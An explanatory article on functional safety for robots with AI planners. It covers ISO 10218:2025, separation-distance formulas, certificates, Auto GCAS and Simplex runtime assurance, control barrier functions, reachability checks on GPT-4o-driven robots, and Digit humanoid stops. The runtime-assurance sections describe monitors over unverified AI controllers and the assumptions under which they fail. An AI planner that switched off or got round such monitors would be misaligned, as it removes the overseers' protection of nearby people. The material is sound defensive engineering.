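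Part 2 assigns a default level to each safety function of the whole installation. The 2011 edition required PL d with two channels for almost all of them. According to IBF Solutions, the new table still requires PL d or SIL 2 for a protective stop, but only PL c or SIL 1 for an emergency stop. The lower level makes sense because an emergency stop helps only if somebody notices the danger and reaches the button, while a protective stop has to work without anyone's help. Designers may depart from a default level if they carry out and document a more comprehensive risk assessment.

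Two channels are no longer the only way to qualify. *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, by the robot-controller maker KEBA, lists an alternative under SIL 2 that requires a dangerous-failure rate below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour but does not require fault tolerance. That limit is equivalent to an average of one dangerous failure in about 258 years of continuous running.

Several other changes affect an arm that shares its workspace:

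- Rules for working close to people, which used to stand in a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, are now part of the standard. The formula for separation distance is in a binding annex.
- Integrators who rely on force limiting have to measure the forces and pressures of a contact. An annex gives limits for 29 regions of the body.
- New safety functions limit how long, or how far, the arm travels while stopping.
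- Safety settings need a checksum, a number calculated from the settings that changes if any of them changes.
- Cybersecurity requirements appear for the first time.

It is debatable how much of this is new in practice. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* presents the biggest conceptual change as one of wording, because the 2025 edition states outright what a careful reader could already infer from the old one. Hartmann and colleagues speak of a "generational overhaul" but expect that leading manufacturers already meet many of the requirements.

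On 7 September 2026, the EU's Official Journal listed both parts of the standard as harmonised standards under the Machinery Directive. A machine that follows them is now presumed to meet the directive's essential safety requirements that the standards cover.

### The separation distance

An arm that shares a workspace can protect people by limiting the force of a contact or by stopping before any contact happens. The second method is speed and separation monitoring. It requires a minimum distance between person and robot, which Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give in the form used by ISO/TS 15066:

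S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and stops. With the usual constant walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, it is 1.6 × (T_r + T_s), where T_r is the reaction time and T_s the stopping time.
- S_r is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake: its speed times T_r.
- S_s is how far it moves while braking. For steady braking, this is half its speed times T_s.
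- C is how far part of a body can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d is the error in the person's measured position.
- Z_r is the error in the robot's own position.

Suppose the arm moves at 1 metre per second towards a person who is walking towards it. The safety system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then stops in 0.3 seconds over 0.15 metres. The intrusion distance and measurement errors add up to 0.20 metres.

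| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement, S_h | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| Robot's movement before braking, S_r | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Robot's movement while braking, S_s | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 | 0.15 m |
| Intrusion and errors, C + Z_d + Z_r | given | 0.20 m |
| Total, S_p | | 1.09 m |

If the scanner triggers the stop at 1.09 metres, the arm has stopped moving by the time the person can touch it. More than half that distance comes from the person's movement, which is why a slow sensor requires so much extra room. Every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres to the distance.

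*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* points out that functional safety standards require worst-case values, including the longest time the software can take and the effect of hardware faults. Typical values measured under favourable laboratory conditions would give a distance that is too short. The distance also depends on how fast the person is assumed to move. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) applies the formula to a UR5 arm but assumes 0.8 metres per second for the person, because the workspace is small. With the paper's other values and steady braking, the distance is about 35 centimetres; at 1.6 metres per second it would be about 53 centimetres.

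According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), the related standard ISO 13855 uses 1.6 metres per second for a walking body but 2.0 metres per second for a reaching hand. In the example, a hand approaching at 2.0 metres per second would raise the distance from 1.09 to 1.25 metres.

The formula also works in reverse. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give the highest speed at which a robot may approach a person at a measured distance *d*. If *a* is the robot's braking deceleration, *v_h* the person's speed and *C* stands for all the allowances together, then:

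v_max = √(v_h² + (a·T_r)² + 2a(d − C)) − a·T_r − v_h

The arm in the example brakes from 1 metre per second in 0.3 seconds, so *a* is 3.33 metres per second squared. Its permitted speed falls quickly as the person comes closer:

| Distance to the person | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 2.00 m | 1.90 m/s |
| 1.09 m | 1.00 m/s |
| 0.70 m | 0.52 m/s |
| 0.50 m | 0.23 m/s |
| 0.36 m | 0 |

Installations often use a simpler rule. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which a horizontal laser scanner monitors an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The arm slows in proportion to how far the person has crossed the warning field, and it stops when the person enters the protective field. With the numbers above, the warning field could begin at 1.09 metres and the protective field at 0.36 metres, because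 a speed that falls linearly between those distances stays below the permitted speed throughout.

That arrangement is safe only if the slowing-down is a safety function. If it is left to ordinary motion software and that software fails, the person reaches the protective field while the arm is still moving at 1 metre per second, and a distance of 36 centimetres is far too short. An integrator who can't rely on the slowing-down has to place the protective field at 1.09 metres.

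This kind of caution slows the arm considerably. Parma and colleagues simulated 15,000 seconds of a pick-and-place task with a person moving nearby. An arm that stayed on its fixed path and followed the speed formula averaged 15 percent of its planned speed and completed 41 laps. With a controller that took the person's acceleration into account and could steer around them, the arm completed 994 laps, though it strayed much further from the planned path. Companies therefore have a strong reason to want cleverer controllers, but Parma and colleagues ran theirs in ROS 2 on an ordinary Linux system, which is not safety-rated.

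### What the planner can and cannot change

None of the terms in the formula depends on the planner's decisions, provided the load and tool stay the same. The walking speed is a constant. The reaction time depends on the scanner, the safety controller and the drives, and the stopping time depends on the brakes, the motors and the mass of the arm. The safely limited speed function keeps the robot at or below 1 metre per second.

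If the planner requests a speed of 2 metres per second, the motion software should reject the request. If that check is missing, the arm accelerates until the safety controller detects that it has passed the limit and stops it. The integrator has to allow for the short overshoot before the stop takes effect. If the planner instead sends the arm straight at the person, the arm still stops in time, because the calculation already assumes that the two are moving directly towards each other.

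The planner can still affect how often the arm stops. If it keeps choosing routes past the packing bench, it will trigger the scanner repeatedly, and a frustrated operator may then try to bypass the scanner.

To help confirm that the planner has not altered the safety settings, a technician can compare the current checksum with the one the integrator recorded when approving the installation. If the two match, nobody has changed the settings, but they may still be wrong for a new task.

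### What a certificate covers

ISO writes standards but does not certify products. A testing body checks a component or robot against the standard, then issues a certificate and technical report that together record which functions it assessed and under what conditions. An invented entry for the example arm might read: safely limited speed, PL d, response time 60 milliseconds, firmware version 4.2, loads up to 10 kilograms, temperatures from 5 to 45 degrees.

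Each part of the entry limits what the buyer may conclude. The function is the speed limit, so the entry gives no assurance about the gripper or the arm's route. PL d does not protect against an integrator entering the wrong limit. Version 4.3 of the firmware needs its own assessment. The 2025 edition makes such details easier to find because the manufacturer's handbook must now give the performance level, failure rate and response time of every safety function. Integrators need the response time in particular to calculate T_r.

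Part 1 treats even a complete arm as "partly completed machinery" (ISO, 2025). Nobody can say how dangerous the arm is until it has a gripper, a workpiece and a place to work. For example, Marvel and Norcross explain in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* that external observer systems in the work area provide separation monitoring. A certificate for the arm alone therefore cannot cover the whole chain from scanner to brakes.

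The standard applies to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public and where the operators are working adults. Hartmann and colleagues list medical robots, household products and service robots for the public among its exclusions. If a certified arm is moved from a factory to a kitchen, the certificate no longer supports a claim that the arm is safe there, even though the hardware is the same.

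*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* states that the sensors and safety controller in its design use components suitable for PL e, and that an assessor could evaluate them with established methods. It explicitly does not claim PL e for the complete robot, because nobody has certified how the robot itself reacts to a stop command.

The integrator's risk assessment covers the whole application, which in the 2025 edition includes the robot, the workpieces, the supporting machinery and the task program. The list of tasks to consider has grown from 10 to 22 and now includes changes to the application and the integration of software. In part 2, ISO (2025) shows why assessing the robot alone isn't enough by comparing a small but harmful load, a hot metal bolt, with a large, harmless box of paper tissues. For the same reason, the standard has dropped the term "collaborative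 robot" and treats only applications as collaborative.

A language model that plans a new task therefore changes part of what the integrator assessed, though the change is sometimes trivial, such as handling the housings in a different order.

### A knife or a heavier part

Suppose the integrator assessed the arm for handling one-kilogram housings with a padded gripper. A user then asks the language model to have the arm cut open some cartons, and a knife with a 20-centimetre blade is on the bench. Later, the user asks it to move a six-kilogram gearbox. The arm can lift ten kilograms, so both requests are within its rated abilities.

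| | With the knife | With the gearbox |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop and STO | still work | still work, but the arm takes longer to stop |
| Speed limit of 1 m/s | holds at the gripper, perhaps not at the tip | holds |
| Separation distance of 1.09 m | too short if measured from the gripper | too short |
| Force limit | may still trigger, but too late to prevent a cut | unreliable if the load setting is wrong |
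| Assessment of contact with a person | no longer applies | no longer applies |
| Assessment of a dropped object | no longer applies | no longer applies |

The heavier part changes the formula's inputs because the motors have more mass to slow down, so braking takes longer. For this reason, the 2025 edition requires stopping data at 33, 66 and 100 percent of speed, load and reach for robots without a function that limits the stop. If the stopping time rises from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, the person's share of the distance grows to 0.96 metres and the braking distance to 0.25 metres, raising the total to 1.51 metres. With the protective field still at 1.09 metres, and the scanner, controller and brakes all working as certified, the arm would in the worst case reach the person 0.37 seconds after the scanner detected them, while still moving at almost half a metre per second.

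An arm with the new stopping-time function slows down whenever it could not otherwise stop in time, but this function needs the correct weight of the load. On some arms, the task program enters that weight. If a language model writes or fills in the program, its guess at the weight enters a safety calculation, and the planner is no longer fully separated from the safety functions. The force limit also depends on the entered weight if the controller estimates contact forces from the motor currents. If the program enters one kilogram and the arm lifts six, the controller interprets the extra weight as a downward push of about 49 newtons. At best, the arm stops at once and someone investigates.

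The knife barely affects the braking, but it extends the arm. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* includes the tool and anything attached to it when calculating the space that a stopping robot may occupy. With 20 centimetres of blade in front of the gripper, the field has to begin 1.29 metres from the gripper. The tip can also move faster than the gripper, by up to 0.4 metres per second if the wrist turns at two radians (about a third of a full turn) each second. The speed monitor won't measure this extra speed if the integrator set it to measure at the fingers.

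A blade weakens force limiting more than it weakens the other safeguards. Fifty newtons produce a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre when spread over a pad of five square centimetres, but 12,500 newtons per square centimetre on a blade edge two centimetres long and 0.02 millimetres wide. IBF Solutions notes that the standard's pressure limits matter most for sharp-edged tools and workpieces, while its force limits usually decide cases of broad contact. A Class I robot would be no safer here, because its 50 newtons are enough to cut someone. Even perfect separation monitoring leaves a risk, because it only ensures that the arm has stopped before a person arrives, and the person can still walk into the stationary knife.

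### Restricting what the planner may choose

The most dependable remedy is to keep dangerous tools away from the arm. If no knife is within reach, the arm cannot pick one up, however the planner interprets a request. Where the work requires cutting, the integrator can put the knife in a tool changer and give each tool a code that the safety controller reads through a safety-rated input. The planner may request either the knife or a padded gripper, but it cannot choose the safety rules for that tool. The controller lets the arm work beside people with the gripper attached, but lets it move with the knife only while a gate is closed.

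For loads, the integrator can approve a family of tasks in advance by assessing its worst case. One such family might be "closed housings of up to six kilograms, carried with the padded gripper between the conveyor and the bench". To meet the required separation distance, the integrator can enlarge the protective field from 1.09 to 1.51 metres, which nearly doubles the area of a circular field, or keep it at 1.09 metres and limit the arm to 0.68 metres per second. That limit comes from solving the distance formula for speed with the slower braking. With either option, the planner can choose any housing, order and position within the family.

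Something other than the planner has to check that a task belongs to the approved family. Weight, tool and position are suitable criteria because the arm or a sensor can measure them, unlike the contents of a closed housing. In a factory, the integrator can often control what is inside the housings by controlling what arrives on the conveyor. This is much of why approved families work better there than they would in a home.

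A person must assess any task outside the approved families before the arm performs it. This takes time, and Hartmann and colleagues expect the measurements and documents required by the 2025 edition to slow commissioning further. A planner can generate new tasks faster than people can assess them, so the list of bounded actions has to limit it to tasks that have already been assessed. Before a developer adds `cut(object)` to that list, for example, the integrator has to reassess the application.

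## Automatic ground collision avoidance: a verified monitor over an unverified controller

An industrial arm can respond to danger by stopping, but an aircraft has to keep flying. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) therefore takes over shortly before the aircraft would crash, flies it away from the ground and returns control to the pilot. Auto GCAS is an example of runtime assurance in which the trusted monitor overrides a human pilot. The design works equally well with a neural network or a language model in place of the pilot, because the monitor does not depend on how the controller makes decisions.

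*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes an incident over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness while turning at almost nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor radioed him. At about the time of the instructor's third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the pilot regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder himself.

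### How the recovery works

Auto GCAS holds a digital map of the terrain and a model of how the aircraft flies. It repeats the same steps throughout the flight:

1. It reads the aircraft's position, speed and attitude from the navigation system.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would take if the recovery began now.
3. It compares that path with the terrain, plus a safety buffer.
4. If the path touches the buffer, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.
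5. It returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

The second step predicts the path the aircraft would fly during a recovery, rather than the pilot's current course. An aircraft diving at a hillside is still safe as long as a pull-up would clear the hill, so the system can wait until almost the last moment to intervene.

To decide how late that moment should be, engineers used a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. They set the limit at 1.5 seconds before the point where a recovery would only just scrape the ground. An automatic recovery that starts later than that does not count as a nuisance, since an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

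Hobbs and colleagues list the system's requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, choose a smaller buffer for low flying or turn the system off. Auto GCAS stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow to pull up, and when a subsystem it relies on has failed. In an industrial arm, by contrast, a fault in a safety channel leads to a stop. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, and a recovery based on false navigation data could roll it upside down and pull it into the ground.

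Lockheed Martin, which developed Auto GCAS with the US Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA, credits it with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, which is probably an earlier count. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, and the laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of these. These figures come from the developers, but without the system it is hard to explain how an aircraft with an unconscious pilot pulled out of a dive.

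The flight tests provide separate evidence. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. If each recovery is an independent trial, the failure rate under conditions like those of the tests is below about 1 in 560, with 95 percent confidence. The system is still in use. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows a technician servicing its components in March 2026.

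### The Simplex design

Auto GCAS follows a pattern that engineers call the Simplex architecture. It has four parts, which a wheeled robot could have too:

| Part | F-16 | Wheeled robot near a wall |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified controller | the pilot | the planner and motion software |
| Monitor | compares the predicted recovery with the terrain | compares the stopping distance with the distance to the wall |
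| Verified backup | roll level and pull up | brake fully |
| Switch | gives control to the recovery, then back to the pilot | passes on the motion software's commands or applies the brakes |

Engineers verify the monitor, the backup and the switch. These parts can be simple because they don't have to carry out the mission. Hobbs and colleagues say the main controller still needs testing even with runtime assurance. Runtime assurance also adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for an attacker, so they advise against it where a simple controller can do the whole job.

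The switch needs a rule for returning control to the planner. If the robot brakes until it is just inside the safe region and the planner accelerates again at once, the brakes and motors alternate many times a second, which wears out both. Auto GCAS avoids this by keeping control until the aircraft is on a clear course. A robot could stay under the backup's control until it has stopped and the planner has requested a new action.

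Pilots trust Auto GCAS partly because they can turn it off, and they are trained to judge when to do so. A robot's operator may need a similar control, but the AI planner should not have it. If the planner could turn off the monitor, the robot would again depend on an unverified component.

### When the robot has to brake

Suppose a wheeled robot drives towards a wall at speed *v*. The monitor needs *t* seconds to detect the danger and apply the brakes, which then slow the robot by *a* metres per second every second.

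As in the separation distance for an industrial arm, the robot covers *v·t* during the delay, and half its speed times the braking time, *v/a*, while it brakes. The robot can stop in time only if its distance *d* from the wall satisfies

d > v·t + v²/(2a)

At 2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking at 2 metres per second squared, the robot travels 0.2 metres during the delay and 1.0 metre while braking, so it needs 1.2 metres to stop.

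A monitor that checks ten times a second needs more room. A robot at 1.21 metres passes one check but is at 1.01 metres by the next. The monitor therefore has to calculate where the robot will be at the next check and brake now if that position is too close. This raises the required distance to 1.4 metres, unless the 0.1-second delay already includes the wait between checks.

Hobbs and colleagues use a similar example to distinguish a permitted state from a safe one. A car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall has not yet hit anything, but no driver can prevent the crash. A state is safe only if the backup can keep the machine out of danger from then on.

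This makes the proof short. The robot starts in a state from which braking works. At each check, the monitor passes on a command only if braking will still work after it, and otherwise brakes. The robot is therefore always in a state from which braking works, and it never touches the wall. The proof does not depend on the planner's goals, so it holds even if the planner makes mistakes, malfunctions or is controlled by an attacker, provided the attacker cannot reach the monitor.

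Now suppose the floor is wet and the brakes achieve only 1 metre per second squared. The stopping distance rises to 2.2 metres. If the monitor still waits until the robot is 1.2 metres from the wall, the robot travels 0.2 metres before it begins to slow and hits the wall at about 1.4 metres per second. The monitor's mathematics is still correct, but it assumes stronger braking than the robot can achieve on the wet floor.

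### Correcting commands continuously

A switch leaves the planner's commands untouched until the robot reaches the limit, then brakes fully. A control barrier function restricts the commands more as the robot gets closer to the wall. Liang's filter for language-model planners works this way.

For the wall, ignoring the delay, *h* is the safety margin, the distance left over after braking:

h = d − v²/(2a)

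The filter then permits only commands that satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −α·h

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. In words, the margin may shrink, but only in proportion to how much of it is left. With α equal to 1 per second, a robot with 2 metres of margin may lose it at up to 2 metres per second, and a robot with half a metre at up to half a metre per second. At zero the margin may not shrink at all, so it never becomes negative.

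For the robot, the inequality sets an upper limit on its acceleration towards the wall, *a*(α*h/v* − 1). At 2 metres per second on a dry floor, with α equal to 1, the limits are as follows:

| Distance to the wall | Margin h | Permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 3 m | at most 1 m/s² |
| 3 m | 2 m | none, but the robot may keep its speed |
| 2 m | 1 m | braking of at least 1 m/s² |
| 1 m | 0 m | full braking, 2 m/s² |

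If an acceleration isn't permitted, the filter replaces it with the nearest permitted value. A larger α delays the correction. With α equal to 2, the robot may still hold its speed at 2 metres from the wall, but it then has to brake harder.

The margin *h* must include the braking distance. If *h* were only the distance to the wall, its rate of change would depend on the robot's speed, which a new acceleration command cannot alter instantly, so the filter would have nothing to correct until it was too late. A suitable *h* is easy to find for one robot and one wall, but Hobbs and colleagues call finding a large safe region the key challenge of the method, and the usual techniques do not scale well to complicated machines. The robot also still needs a backup for cases where limits conflict, such as when it is between two moving carts and cannot satisfy both inequalities at once.

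The Robotarium, a laboratory that lets outsiders run programs on its small wheeled robots over the internet, uses control barrier functions to prevent collisions. Its operators cannot check every program in advance, so a filter based on these functions corrects each program's commands while it runs, without relying on knowledge of how the program works. The same kind of filter can be placed beneath a VLA.

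### Neural networks with a simpler backup

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a Simplex system for machines controlled by neural networks. The networks run under Linux, which Nesti and colleagues treat as untrustworthy. The monitor and a simpler controller run separately under a system with predictable timing. The monitor switches to the simpler controller when the machine nears a dangerous state, and can also do so when a network's output arrives late.

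Nesti and colleagues' first test machine was a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to a rotating arm that has to keep it upright. Cutting the power would make the pole fall, as it would a humanoid, so the backup has to keep balancing it. They calculated the region of angles and speeds from which the backup is certain to recover the pole, and the monitor switches to the backup before the pole leaves that region. The second machine was a four-wheeled rover with a camera and a laser scanner. They could not write equations for every danger it might meet, so its monitor enforces simpler limits on speed and on distance from obstacles.

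In both cases the backup prevented faults that the learned controller would have caused. These demonstrations used two laboratory machines and do not provide a failure rate. Nesti and colleagues also warn that switching back and forth between two controllers can make the machine unstable, even if each controller is stable by itself.

### A backup that nobody has verified

Unlike a braking routine, an escape route for several aircraft flying close together is hard to verify. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that the backup controller need not be verified in advance if the monitor checks each of its plans before use.

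At every step, the main controller proposes a command and the backup controller extends it into a complete plan that ends safely, for example with every aircraft flying away from the others. The monitor simulates the plan. If it is safe, the monitor stores it and the aircraft carry out its first command. If it is unsafe, or if the simulation takes too long, the aircraft follow the last stored plan. They therefore always have a plan that has passed the check. The proof assumes that the aircraft start with a safe plan and that the monitor never accepts an unsafe one, but it assumes nothing about either controller.

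Mehmood and colleagues tested this on simulated F-16s. The aircraft started evenly spaced around a circle up to 90,000 feet across, and the main controller sent each one straight to the opposite side, so they would all meet in the middle. The backup was a set of neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for two aircraft. The tests compared these networks alone with the same networks under the monitor, which required a separation of 1,500 feet.

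| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the networks alone sent the aircraft on long detours. The monitor allowed much straighter routes because it intervened only when separation was at risk. In another simulation, 12 robots crossed a circle in the same way. The monitor rejected ten proposed plans, and all the robots arrived without colliding.

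In the test with 15 aircraft, the closest pair cleared the limit by only half a foot. The margin could be this small because the monitor predicted the flights with the same model that moved the simulated aircraft. Real aircraft in gusty wind would need a wider margin.

Computing time is another practical limit. A laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. If it simulates 15 aircraft in turn, it covers roughly seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions, but the aircraft start nearly a minute's flight from the centre. Faster code or more processors would help. When the check is slow, the aircraft fall back on stored plans more often, so they make less progress but stay safe.

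### Checking every position the robot could reach

A single simulation predicts one path, while reachability analysis calculates every state a machine could be in at each moment, given the uncertainty in its measurements and movements. Suppose the robot near the wall measures its speed as 2 metres per second, with a possible error of 0.1, and its brakes achieve between 1 and 2 metres per second squared. It could stop anywhere from 1.1 to 2.4 metres ahead, so it may continue only if the wall is more than 2.4 metres away.

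In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025) applied this to robots controlled by GPT-4o, a general language model from OpenAI. The model received the robot's position, laser measurements and distance to the goal. It returned forward and turning speeds for the next three to five steps, rather than choosing from a list of bounded actions.

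A safety layer then calculated the reachable positions for each step. If any of them overlapped an obstacle, the layer adjusted the speeds. If no adjustment worked, the robot followed its previous safe plan, which ended in a stop. Hafez and colleagues estimated the reachable positions from 600 recorded steps of driving in an empty space, without writing down equations for the robot's motion.

The method was tested on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, in an obstacle course and a furnished house, and on a physical JetRacer model car in a laboratory. Neither robot hit anything, but Hafez and colleagues do not report the number of runs, so the tests illustrate the method without measuring its reliability.

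For the TurtleBot3, one check took from 0.04 seconds, with three obstacles and three steps, to 0.22 seconds, with five obstacles and ten steps. At half a metre per second, the robot moves 11 centimetres during the longest check, so the delay *t* has to include the checking time. But looking several steps ahead let the TurtleBot3 pass within 10 centimetres of an obstacle, whereas a filter that looked only one step ahead had to keep it 50 centimetres away and still allowed some collisions.

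The guarantee applies to stationary obstacles that the robot senses completely and immediately. In the laboratory, ten cameras tracked the car's position, which is much better information than most robots have. Hafez and colleagues point to existing methods for handling moving obstacles but did not test them.

### What the proofs assume

All these methods can show that the machine will not cross a defined limit, whatever the planner requests. The conclusion depends on four assumptions about the machine and its surroundings, each of which can fail near the wall:

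| Assumption | How it can fail | A possible check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model of the motion is correct | the floor is wet | compare the actual braking with the expected braking | the first wet patch, until the robot brakes on it |
| The sensors are correct | the wall is made of glass | compare the laser with a second type of sensor | a wall that neither sensor detects |
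| The monitor responds in time | another program occupies the processor | brake if the monitor's regular signal stops | a delay shorter than the time allowed for the signal |
| The backup works | a brake wears out | test the brakes at the start of each day | a brake that fails in the afternoon |

The robot also has to start in a safe state. If a box falls off a shelf half a metre in front of it, the robot is already too close to stop, whatever command it receives.

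A proof about the monitor's method does not cover the computer it runs on. If that computer crashes once a month, the robot is unprotected once a month, even if the monitor's rule is correct. The monitor therefore also needs a performance level or safety integrity level, like the speed limit on an industrial arm.

Distance limits also don't cover semantic hazards, such as a robot carrying acid into a nursery. Monitors that check written rules about tasks address some of these hazards, but someone has to write the rules first.

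### Monitoring the assumptions

Supporters of runtime assurance reply that the machine can check many of these assumptions as it runs. Auto GCAS, for example, tests its supporting subsystems and stays inactive after a failure. Hobbs and colleagues recommend regular "heartbeat" signals, which reveal when a component has stopped, and checks that sensor readings are plausible. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) call for similar checks on learned components. A network that detects pedestrians should come with a written statement of the conditions in which it is reliable, and it should report "unknown" outside them.

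This reply works well for slowly changing conditions that the robot can measure. If the robot tests its brakes gently every few minutes and finds they have lost half their effect, it can limit its speed to 1.45 metres per second so that it again stops within 1.2 metres. The designer can instead assume the floor is always wet and have the robot brake at 2.2 metres. The robot then needs no braking test, but it will be slower than necessary on most days.

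Designers can add checks only for failures that somebody has thought of, though, and some failures give no warning. A gentle test on dry tiles does not reveal the puddle around the corner, and a laser that shines through a glass door returns a plausible distance to the wall behind it.

Detecting a failure also helps only if the robot still has a safe response available. When Auto GCAS detects a fault and stays inactive, it does no harm, but it leaves the pilot without ground collision protection. A wheeled robot can usually slow down or stop if it loses a sensor. But if it detects weak brakes when it is already on the wet floor, 1.2 metres from the wall, it will still hit the wall.

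The extra checks can fail too, and adding a monitor for every monitor would never end. Engineers therefore keep the last component simple enough to verify completely. They can also verify the parts separately, with a written list of what each part assumes and guarantees, and then confirm that every assumption matches another part's guarantee. No component can guarantee assumptions about the world outside the machine, such as the grip of the floor. Those need measurements, a generous margin or a rule about where the robot may drive.

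Each check also adds false alarms. If ten checks each stop the robot needlessly once in a thousand hours, together they stop it about once every hundred hours. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot thought a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off.

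## The Digit humanoid: when cutting power makes the robot fall

Digit is a two-legged robot that carries and stacks bins in warehouses and factories. Its maker, Agility Robotics of Salem, Oregon, faces a problem similar to that of Auto GCAS's designers, because a walking robot cannot respond to a fault by switching off. If its motors lose power, it falls on whatever is beside it. The newest model, Digit 5, weighs 129 kilograms and is 1.81 metres tall, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*.

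### How Digit's stop changed

According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, when the company built the third generation of Digit, the robot's only safety function was a remote emergency stop. Somebody at a distance could halt the robot before it walked into a person, but only if they were watching. If the button simply cut the power, the robot would then fall near that person.

Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot. Such a controller can stop a robot without anyone pressing a button, for example when a gate opens. But it created a new hazard, because Digit could now fall whenever communication failed. Agility does not explain why, but safety links usually treat a lost signal as a request to stop, since the receiver cannot distinguish a broken connection from an emergency. A robot arm that stops for this reason loses a few minutes of work. If Digit's link failed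 once every 1,000 hours, the robot would fall that often without any danger to justify stopping it.

Agility Robotics gave the next version an onboard safety controller, a category 1 stop and an emergency stop button on the robot, all announced in March 2025. The controller intervenes if the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision. If the connection fails, Digit comes to a controlled stop before the power goes off. A lost connection therefore no longer makes the robot fall, but Digit will still fall if its battery, motors or balance control fails before the stop is finished.

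Agility did not consider this enough to protect people nearby, so it put every deployed Digit behind barriers. These keep people out of reach, but they take up floor space and rule out shared work. Daniel Diez, the company's chief business officer, argues in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) that a warehouse cannot surround each of 150 robots with a "10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls" (about 3 by 6 metres, if the figures are in feet).

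Agility unveiled Digit 5 on 15 September 2026 and intends it to work without barriers. When a person comes too close, a separate safety controller makes the robot stop or sit down. The robot can switch off its motors when it sits, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *İnsan yaklaşınca irkilen robot tanıtıldı*. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, says in TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* that the response depends on what kind of human presence the robot detects. Without barriers, safety depends on the robot detecting people reliably and lowering its 129 kilograms safely when it sits near them.

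### Why zero torque is not a safe state

An industrial arm has a fixed base, and brakes hold its joints when the power goes off. Digit has to balance by keeping its feet under its weight. Synapticon, which sells motor drives and safety systems for humanoids, compares such a robot to an inverted pendulum in its white paper *Advanced Functional Safety for Humanoid Robots*. An inverted pendulum behaves like a broom balanced on a palm.

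Brakes in the legs would not solve the problem. To stop walking, a robot has to put a foot far enough ahead of its centre of mass to absorb its forward motion. In a simple model with all the mass at one height, that distance is

x = v·√(h/g)

where *v* is the walking speed, *h* the height of the centre of mass and *g* the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. Suppose the centre of mass is 0.9 metres up and the toes reach 12 centimetres ahead of it. At 1 metre per second, *x* is 30 centimetres, so a robot that locked its joints would tip over its toes. It has to take another step, which requires working leg motors. Below about 0.4 metres per second, it could stop where it stands.

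A stiff pole as tall as Digit 5, released from a five-degree lean, would hit the floor in about 1.3 seconds, with its top moving at 7.3 metres per second. If it also weighed as much as Digit 5, the fall would release about 1,150 joules, as much as a ten-kilogram sack dropped from nearly 12 metres. A robot whose knees buckle falls differently, so these figures only indicate the scale.

In Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, makers of humanoids said they knew of nobody seriously hurt or killed by such a robot. This is weak evidence that falls are harmless, since barriers have kept people away from robots like Digit.

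### What a controlled stop must do

A balancing robot has to slow down, reach a pose it can hold without torque, and only then remove the power. An ordinary category 1 stop doesn't require the stable pose, which is fine for an arm with brakes. A humanoid that stops upright will fall when it loses power, so it has to sit or kneel first.

The robot can also stand still with the power on, as in a category 2 stop, which is useful for letting someone pass. On an arm, monitored standstill protects people during such a stop by cutting power if the arm moves. A standing humanoid always sways a little, so the same function would cut its power and make it fall.

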